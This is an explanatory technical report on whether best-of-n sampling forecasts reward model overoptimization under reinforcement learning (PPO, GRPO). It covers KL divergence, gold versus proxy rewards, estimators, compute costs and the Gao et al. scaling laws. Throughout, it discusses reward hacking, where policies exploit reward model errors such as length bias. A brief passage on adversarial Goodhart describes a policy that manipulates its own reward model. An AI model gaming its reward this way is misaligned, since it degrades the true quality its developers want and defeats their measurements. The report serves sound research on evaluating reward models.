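# Best-of-n sampling as a test of how reward models hold up under reinforcement learning

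## Reward models and the two ways of optimizing against them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers train language models against such scores when no program can check the quality they want, such as the faithfulness of a summary or the helpfulness of a reply. The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on responses that people wrote. They then ask people, many thousands of times, which of two responses is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the language model that writes the responses the *policy*, and the *initial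 policy* is the policy before the final stage.

A reward model's scores are estimates, and some are wrong, so any method that searches for high-scoring responses will also find some that the reward model overrates. Developers have two main ways to search: they can draw many responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling, or they can use reinforcement learning to change the policy. Best-of-n sampling is much simpler, and this report examines whether it predicts what reinforcement learning will do with the same reward model.

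### How comparisons become scores

RLHF starts from comparisons because people can choose between two responses more easily than they can write an ideal one. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it sets the probability of that preference at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

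where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the choices that people made come out as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own, and a 4.2 from one reward model can't be compared directly with a 4.2 from another. Researchers who compare reward models have to align the scales first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy's responses averaged zero.

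A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models of this kind for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, the larger model agreed with human labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). Even so, the reward model failed under optimization, as discussed below.

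### Proxy reward and gold reward

The *proxy reward* is the score that a policy is optimized to raise. The *gold reward* is the standard that researchers accept as the measure of true quality, which may be human judgment, a checked answer to a mathematics problem, or the score of another, larger reward model.

That last option judges one reward model by another. Gao and colleagues chose it because they needed gold measurements at many degrees of optimization and wanted to detect small differences, which would have made human labels too expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, holding back a tenth for validation. They could then get a gold score for any response by running the 6-billion-parameter model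 once.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the setup with open models, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. They deliberately made the gold model larger because human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully, and a much smaller proxy has a similar difficulty capturing the gold model's preferences.

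Gao and colleagues concede that a gold reward model is a limited substitute for human labelers. The proxy and gold models may share errors, and a response that both wrongly score highly will count as a real improvement. The setup also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. A gold model can therefore show convincingly that a proxy has failed, but its agreement with the proxy is weaker evidence that people would agree too.

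### Best-of-n and KL divergence

In *best-of-n*, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the one with the highest proxy reward is the result:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling is also called reranking or rejection sampling. It doesn't change the policy's weights, so removing the reward model restores the initial policy. The only adjustable parameter is $n$. At $n=1$ there is no optimization, and a larger $n$ provides more samples to choose from.

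Selection does change which responses come out, though, and researchers need a measure of how much. They use the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the initial policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the optimized policy's responses are now than they were under the initial policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a divergence of one nat means that the responses have become about 2.7 times as probable on (geometric) average.

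For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated directly as $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, without estimating it from samples. It is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao and colleagues went as far as 60,000 samples per prompt, which is only about 10 nats, because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less. Then the altered policy writes the next batch. The target is

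$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$$

The first term is the average proxy reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and the developer chooses its weight, $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the initial one, leaving it less room to increase the reward. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. How much protection it gives is less certain. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping the training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

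PPO (proximal policy optimization) was the standard algorithm for this in early RLHF systems. Alongside the policy, it trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward. The *advantage* is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. PPO makes a response's tokens more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. To keep each update small, PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, this removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the band. The clip restrains each step relative to the one before, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move over thousands of steps. Coste and colleagues, for example, trained for 3,000 steps.

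*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which drops the value function and with it a network about as large as the policy. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the group supplies its own baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

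Every token in the response gets that same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the training loss. The original experiments used 64 responses per question and a $\beta$ of 0.04. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as widely adopted, partly because it needs no value model.

If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, best-of-4 returns the last and discards the others. GRPO subtracts the mean (3) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (1.87), which gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. It then makes the first two responses less probable and the fourth more probable, and samples the next group from the updated policy. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute no reward signal. *RePO* (2025) reports that this happens most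 on prompts that are far too easy or far too hard, and when the policy's responses have lost their variety.

### Overoptimization

Suppose that the people who compared responses only ever saw ones of 50 to 200 words, and that in this range the longer response was usually better because it left less out. A reward model could fit those choices well with the rule that longer is better. Suppose too that readers in fact lose patience after 200 words. With invented numbers on a common scale:

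| Length of response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | 1 |
| 200 words | 2 | 2 |
| 300 words | 3 | 1.5 |
| 600 words | 6 | 0 |

For a policy that starts at 100 words, the proxy reward and the gold reward both rise until it reaches 200. Past 200 words, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Optimization past this point is called *overoptimization*. The *proxy–gold gap*, the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in gold reward, is zero at 200 words and six points at 600.

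Best-of-16 will expose the reward model's fault if the initial policy sometimes produces rambling responses, because it will select them. If the policy almost never produces more than 200 words, best-of-16 will return responses near the ideal length, and the reward model will look sound.

Real reward models have shown a bias toward longer text. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the correlation between score and length from the first language-model work on RLHF to current reward models. The bias is hard to remove because length also carries some real information about quality, and methods that suppress it can make a reward model less accurate overall.

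In the same reward-modeling work, Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimization directly, using human judgments as the gold standard. They trained several policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with their preferences.

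The general principle has the name Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues sort its causes with a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and the sorting matters for any test of reward models. The mildest cause is noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random error, and both follow normal distributions, then the share of a proxy gain that is real equals

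$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward. Because it still rises, this kind of noise can't explain a decline in the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to what the taxonomy calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range the reward model was trained on, as in the 600-word case. In causal Goodhart, length and quality are correlated only because informative responses tend to be long, so selecting for length produces padding. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues judged the GPT-3-series models they used incapable of this, and cautioned that their results might not hold for systems that can do it, a caveat that matters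 more for current models.

### Does the cheap method forecast the expensive one?

Finding a reward model's flaws through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days training one policy of 6.7 billion parameters. They also ran a comparison that needed less compute, using best-of-n to select summaries by either their reward models or ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap, at increasing values of $n$. Quality peaked at a smaller $n$ and a lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. Researchers have given grounds for three different answers to whether a curve of quality against $n$ also predicts what PPO or GRPO would do.

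One view is that best-of-n sampling does show how a reward model will hold up under reinforcement learning. Both methods optimize the same score, so both should run into the same errors. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward follows proxy reward in a similar way under each method, even though the two differ greatly in how far they move from the initial policy.

Best-of-n sampling may be too weak a test of a reward model, because it can only choose among responses that the initial policy already writes. A response with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear in a thousand samples, whereas reinforcement learning can make it common by raising the probability of its parts a little at each step.

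According to the remaining answer, best-of-n does not measure some properties that training depends on, however large $n$ becomes. It uses only the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them. If the four scores above change from 1, 2, 3 and 6 to 1, 2, 3 and 4, best-of-4 still returns the same response. Under GRPO, however, the third response's advantage rises from zero to +0.45, so training now reinforces that response.

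## How the best-of-n test is run and what it costs

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare ways of scoring summaries because it was simple, although they also called it inefficient. It has since become a routine test of reward models, usually in five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a policy to write the responses. This policy is the *generator*.
2. Draw a pool of $N$ responses to each prompt.
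3. Score every response in the pool with each reward model under test.
4. Obtain gold scores for the responses.
5. For each $n$ up to $N$, calculate the average proxy reward and the average gold reward of the response that a reward model would pick out of $n$. Plot both against $n$, or against the KL divergence that corresponds to it.

The capital $N$ is the size of the pool, and the small $n$ is the number of responses that compete in each selection.

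*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with $n$ running from 1 to 405. Small Gemma models wrote the responses, and a reward model built on Mistral 7B supplied the gold scores. All three proxy rewards rose with $n$. The ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gave its own picks the highest scores of the three, but the gold model gave those picks the lowest, so a ranking by proxy score alone would have put the worst reward model first.

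To measure the proxy–gold gap, Gao and colleagues had to give both rewards the same zero and a common scale. They divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, then rescaled each proxy's scores so that the preference probabilities they implied fitted the gold model's as closely as possible on held-out data. Rescaling doesn't change the best-of-n picks, but it does change the size of the gap, so two studies that scale their rewards differently can report different gaps for the same picks.

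### Estimating every n from one pool

The obvious way to estimate the gold reward at $n=100$ is to draw 100 responses, get the gold score of the one with the highest proxy reward, and repeat. Each gold score uses up 100 responses, and $n=200$ needs new draws. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives a better method in an appendix. The method is to draw one pool of $N$ responses and average the best-of-n result over every subset of $n$ responses from that pool.

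There is no need to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the pool by proxy reward from lowest to highest, so that $y_{(1)}$ has the lowest score and $y_{(N)}$ the highest. The response in position $i$ wins a subset if the subset contains it and the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. That happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets, where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. Its weight, $w_i$, is that share of the subsets, and the estimate for a prompt is the weighted sum

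$$\hat{R}_n(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, r_{\text{gold}}(x, y_{(i)})$$

and the researcher averages it over all the prompts. Replacing the gold scores with the proxy scores gives the proxy curve.

Take a pool of four responses with proxy rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, and suppose that their gold rewards are 1, 2, 4 and 3. There are six possible pairs. The lowest-scoring response wins none of them, the next wins one, the next wins two, and the highest-scoring response wins three, so the weights for $n=2$ are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The same four responses provide the whole curve:

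| n | Weights, lowest to highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 4.33 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 5.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 |

The gold reward peaks at $n=3$ and then falls, because the response with the highest proxy reward is only the second best.

The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many pools would equal the true value for each $n$. An estimate from a single pool can still be well off, and the error grows as $n$ approaches $N$. The top response has a weight of $n/N$, so at $n=N$ the estimate for a prompt depends on only one gold score. With a pool of 1,000, the estimate is about as steady as a plain average of 19 gold scores per prompt at $n=100$, and of three at $n=500$.

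This is a problem because overoptimization, if it appears at all, appears at large $n$. Neighboring estimates also depend on the same few responses, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. This can produce a smooth, convincing decline that a second pool would not reproduce. The usual protections are more prompts, or a pool several times larger than the largest $n$ on the plot. It isn't clear which is better for a fixed budget. In a conference talk titled *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, researchers reported that extra responses helped more than extra prompts. But they were studying how well reward models distinguish better responses from worse ones, and best-of-n curves may behave differently.

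### What the test costs

Suppose a developer wants to compare 20 reward models on 500 prompts, with 1,000 responses to each. The generator produces the 500,000 responses once, and all 20 reward models score the same pool, for a total of 10 million scores. Scoring a response takes much less compute than generating one, because the reward model processes the finished response in one pass, whereas the generator runs a pass for every token it generates.

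Published figures allow a rough estimate of the compute needed. Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, and generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours. At that rate, 500,000 responses would take 28 GPU-hours. For scoring with larger models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give figures in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts with four or more responses each. A typical reward model of 8 billion parameters took about eight minutes to score the benchmark. At that rate, scoring 500,000 responses would take about nine GPU-hours with one reward model and about 180 with all 20.

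Reinforcement learning shares much less work between reward models. Each one needs its own training run, because the policy's responses depend on the scores it has received so far. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, and each run used 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours. Twenty such runs would take 15,360 GPU-hours. With three random seeds per reward model, as in Coste and colleagues' main PPO comparison, the total would be about 46,000. Even if an 8-billion-parameter generator needed ten times as much compute as the smaller one, the best-of-n test would take about a thirtieth of the compute needed to run PPO once for each reward model. These figures come from different hardware and response lengths, so they support only an order-of-magnitude comparison.

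The difference grows with each new reward model. A twenty-first reward model adds 500,000 scorings to the best-of-n test, while PPO needs another full training run. PPO is also complicated to implement when the reward model and the policy divide text into tokens differently, so Malik and colleagues trained only with reward models that used the policy's tokenizer. Their best-of-n experiments didn't have this restriction, and they tested 113 reward models on the same pool of 16 responses per prompt.

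A training run also measures more than the reward model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that the result depends on ad hoc choices of algorithm, compute and hyperparameters. For instance, a policy may do badly because of a poor learning rate.

Kim and colleagues still thought best-of-n took a lot of compute. In their own version, each reward model had to score more than 500,000 responses, 1,024 for each of 500 mathematics problems, so they looked for a smaller benchmark that would predict the results. But checks that take less compute can miss overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed and compared their losses on held-out preference data. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses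 did.

#### The price of gold labels

All the reward models can share the gold scores too, since a response's gold score doesn't depend on which reward model is being tested. Each response in the pool is generated once, scored 20 times by reward models and given one gold score. Gold scores make up more than half the total cost when one gold score costs more than a generation and 20 reward model scores together.

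Gold scores take almost no compute when a program can check the answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used tasks of this kind, including programming problems with unit tests. A gold reward model takes more compute, depending on its size. The gold model of Coste and colleagues was about eight times as large as 20 of their 44-million-parameter proxies combined, so with a similar set of reward models, gold scoring would take by far the largest share of the scoring compute.

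Human labels account for most of the cost in almost every case. Paying people to judge 500,000 responses would be too expensive, so a researcher would label only those that a reward model selects. One pick per prompt for each of 20 reward models and ten values of $n$ still comes to 100,000 labels, or fewer if some picks coincide. That is more than the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward models.

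*WebGPT* avoided most of this expense by training a second reward model on a separate part of the human data and using its scores as the gold reward. The second model's predictions matched human preferences well up to $n=64$. The paper predicts that the method would become too optimistic at large enough $n$, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors as well. Saving money on gold labels this way therefore makes the curve less reliable at large $n$, where a decline is most likely.

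### Which policy writes the responses

The natural generator is the policy the developer intends to train, because reinforcement learning starts from its responses. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT both to generate the best-of-n pool and as the initial policy for PPO. This open model had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no training on preferences.

Malik and colleagues also preferred it because it was weaker than the alternatives. They tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but these got too many of their 16 responses right. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, a random pick is right 94% of the time, so a perfect reward model can add only six percentage points, compared with 50 if eight are correct. With the stronger generators, reward models that did well on one task no longer tended to do well on the others, and the researchers took this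 as a further sign that the scores had lost their meaning.

Frick and colleagues handled the same problem by selecting prompts. They drew 32 responses per prompt from each of four generators, including GPT-4o-mini, and, with some exceptions, discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. The upper limit removes prompts that are too easy, and the lower limit removes those whose only correct response may be a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question, reached through nonsensical reasoning.

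Both solutions make it easier to tell reward models apart, but make the test less like the training run. A strong policy makes different mistakes from a weak one, and probably more plausible ones. It will also train on the easy prompts that the filter removes, where incorrect responses with a high proxy reward may be rare at first and common later. The choice of prompts also affects how closely the test resembles training. *APLOT* (2025), a paper on a method for training reward models, used 300 prompts from outside the distribution of the training data, which make the test harder than familiar prompts would.

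The sampling method is a smaller choice with similar effects. Coste and colleagues normally restricted each token to the most probable candidates that together made up 90% of the probability, but they removed this limit during PPO training. The limit keeps odd responses that depend on unlikely tokens out of the best-of-n pool, but PPO could still encounter and reinforce them.

### What to read from the curves and what to forecast

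Researchers also differ in what they take from the finished plot. Three readings are common:

- The proxy–gold gap at a chosen $n$. Gao and colleagues treat the gap as an indication of how far optimization has exploited the reward model.
- The value of $n$ at which the gold reward peaks. A later peak means that the reward model tolerates more selection before quality suffers.
- The gold reward lost between the peak and the largest $n$. It is zero if the curve never declines, which is the standard in *APLOT*: proxy and gold reward should both keep rising.

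Developers may also want to forecast different outcomes of training: the proxy–gold gap, or the gold reward of either the best or the final checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during the run). Published studies differ in which outcome they report. Malik and colleagues gave the result of the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, while Coste and colleagues compared final performance after a fixed number of steps.

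These choices can reverse a ranking. Here are invented results for two reward models, A and B, whose proxy rewards happen to be identical:

| n | Proxy reward (A and B) | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

At $n=64$, A looks better because its gap is 0.5, compared with 1.0 for B. But B looks better on two other measures. It peaks at $n=256$ instead of 64, and its loss at the largest $n$ is 0.1 instead of 0.6. B's gap is also slightly smaller than A's at $n=1{,}024$.

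Now suppose the developer trains a policy on each:

| Training steps | Proxy reward (A and B) | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Training on reward model A produces the higher peak gold reward (1.8, against 1.4 for B), but training on B produces the higher final one (1.3 against 0.6). A reward model's *exploitability* is the gold reward lost or forgone when a policy trains on it, and this example shows both. The policy trained on A ends 1.2 points below its peak. The policy trained on B loses only 0.1, but its peak is 0.4 below A's.

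Frick and colleagues keep this distinction in their best-of-n scores. They report the highest gold reward anywhere on the curve, which takes little account of any later decline, and separately the gold reward at the largest $n$. Kim and colleagues instead reduce the entire plot to one number, the degree of overoptimization:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are smooth curves fitted to the gold and proxy results, and $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The numerator is the area between the curves, and a value near zero means they stay close together. A single number makes it easy to rank many reward models, but a gap that opens early and stays small can give the same $\gamma$ as one that opens late but grows large, even though the two patterns call for different decisions about when to stop training.

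Which outcome to forecast depends largely on whether the developer can measure gold reward during the run. If a program can check the answers, the developer can easily test every checkpoint and keep the best, so A is the better choice. If the gold standard is human judgment and the budget covers only one evaluation at the end, the developer may never learn that A's policy peaked a thousand steps earlier, so B is safer.

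## How true quality rises and falls with distance from the initial policy

Forecasting where a training run will peak requires a rule that links gold reward to the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues found one rule for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. Both use the KL divergence from the initial policy to measure optimization, and under both the gold reward rises and then falls. But the curves have different shapes, and the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

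### The KL formula for best-of-n

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, does not depend on the prompt, the policy or the reward model, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. We can therefore replace each response's score with its quantile $u$, the share of the initial policy's responses that score lower. A response with $u=0.9$ scores higher than 90% of them. A single response from the initial policy is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1, so the density of $u$ is 1 throughout that range.

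The best of $n$ responses has a quantile below $u$ only if all $n$ responses do, and the probability of that is $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the chosen response's quantile, $n u^{n-1}$. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen responses:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

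The last step holds because the remaining integral equals $-1/n$.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, gives a rough check on the KL divergence. Best-of-n roughly keeps the top $1/n$ of the distribution. A policy that sampled only from that top slice would make each response in it $n$ times as probable, so its KL divergence from the initial policy would be exactly $\log n$. The best of $n$ responses sometimes falls below the slice, so the KL divergence of best-of-n is lower, by almost one nat when $n$ is large.

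The same density gives the average quantile of the chosen response, $n/(n+1)$. This is also the probability that the chosen response gets a higher proxy reward than a fresh response from the initial policy.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring a fresh response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

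The derivation assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. They give the example of a policy with two responses, each with a probability of one half, one of which scores higher. As $n$ grows, best-of-n returns the better response almost every time. That response is then only twice as probable as before, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at $n=64$ and keeps growing with $n$.

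Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats, so it is nearly exact when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. For example, if the most probable response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.8, its probability is about 2 in 10 billion. The error is then at most 0.0004 nats at $n=1{,}000$, but the bound rises to about 1.5 nats at $n=60{,}000$. One-word answers or a policy that keeps repeating itself can break the condition at a much smaller $n$. A plot of gold reward against $n$ remains correct in these cases, but converting $n$ to KL divergence makes the policy look farther from its starting point than it is.

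### Two laws for gold reward

Gao and colleagues optimized against their proxy reward models with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The initial policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and the prompts were instructions for a broad range of language tasks. In each comparison, the response that the gold model scored higher was always labeled as the preferred one. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with no KL penalty, except in the experiments that tested the penalty.

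They expressed their results in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it followed

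$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In each law, a larger $\alpha$ raises the whole curve, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimization starts to hurt. The logarithm makes the second curve bend much more slowly at large distances.

The evidence for the best-of-n law is better than the evidence for the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law's form when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, a distance of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to $n=60{,}000$, and the law predicted the new results well. They also fitted the reinforcement learning law to the early part of each PPO curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen complete curves and chosen a form that fit them. The reinforcement learning law also can't be right near $d=0$, because its slope there is infinite. A version with a finite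 slope extrapolated substantially worse, so they kept the one that worked at larger distances.

Part of the best-of-n law has a theoretical explanation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that if gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy within $K$ nats of the initial one can raise the average gold reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is proportional to $d$. A square-root limit also holds for rewards between zero and a maximum $R_{\max}$, where the gain can't exceed $R_{\max}\sqrt{K/2}$, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025). These limits fit the initial rise of the gold reward, but they don't explain its fall.

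#### How the coefficients change

In both laws, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models held up better. The trend was roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in parameters lowering $\beta$ by about the same amount. Under best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changed with reward model size, but under reinforcement learning it hardly changed, so Gao and colleagues could treat it as a constant.

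"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" models true reward under best-of-n sampling as $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and ties the two coefficients to causes of Goodhart's law. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so if $\alpha$ is lower than the slope of the proxy reward, the difference reflects noise in the scores. The paper attributes most of the $\beta$ term to responses outside the reward model's training range.

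Training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons also raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with model size. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. But the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked and the proxy–gold gap were almost the same for both. The researchers tested only these two sizes, but if the result holds more widely, a developer could look for the peak with a small generator and save compute.

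The laws describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", best-of-100 selected an answer about tornadoes, and best-of-30,000 selected one about potholes. The gold reward fell from 0.48 for the sponge answer to −0.34 for the tornado answer, then rose to 0.55 for the pothole answer, which was higher than the score for the correct answer, the sponge.

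### Where the curves peak

Each law implies a distance at which the gold reward is highest. Under best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One plot caption in the paper by Gao and colleagues gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Under reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at

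$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

Gao and colleagues published their coefficients only as points on plots, so the values here are illustrative. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d=2$, or 4 nats, with a gold reward of 1. Reaching that peak takes about 150 samples per prompt. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=4.48$, or 20 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1.4 billion samples per prompt to get that far from the initial policy.

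The location of the reinforcement learning peak depends only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. Multiplying both coefficients by 0.6 therefore leaves the peak at 20 nats but lowers the whole curve. This makes the example look more like the experiments, in which the gold reward rises more slowly with KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n but reaches a higher peak.

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed | Gold reward, best-of-n (α=1, β=0.25) | Gold reward, reinforcement learning (α=0.6, β=0.24) |
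|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.4 billion | −0.54 | 1.08 |

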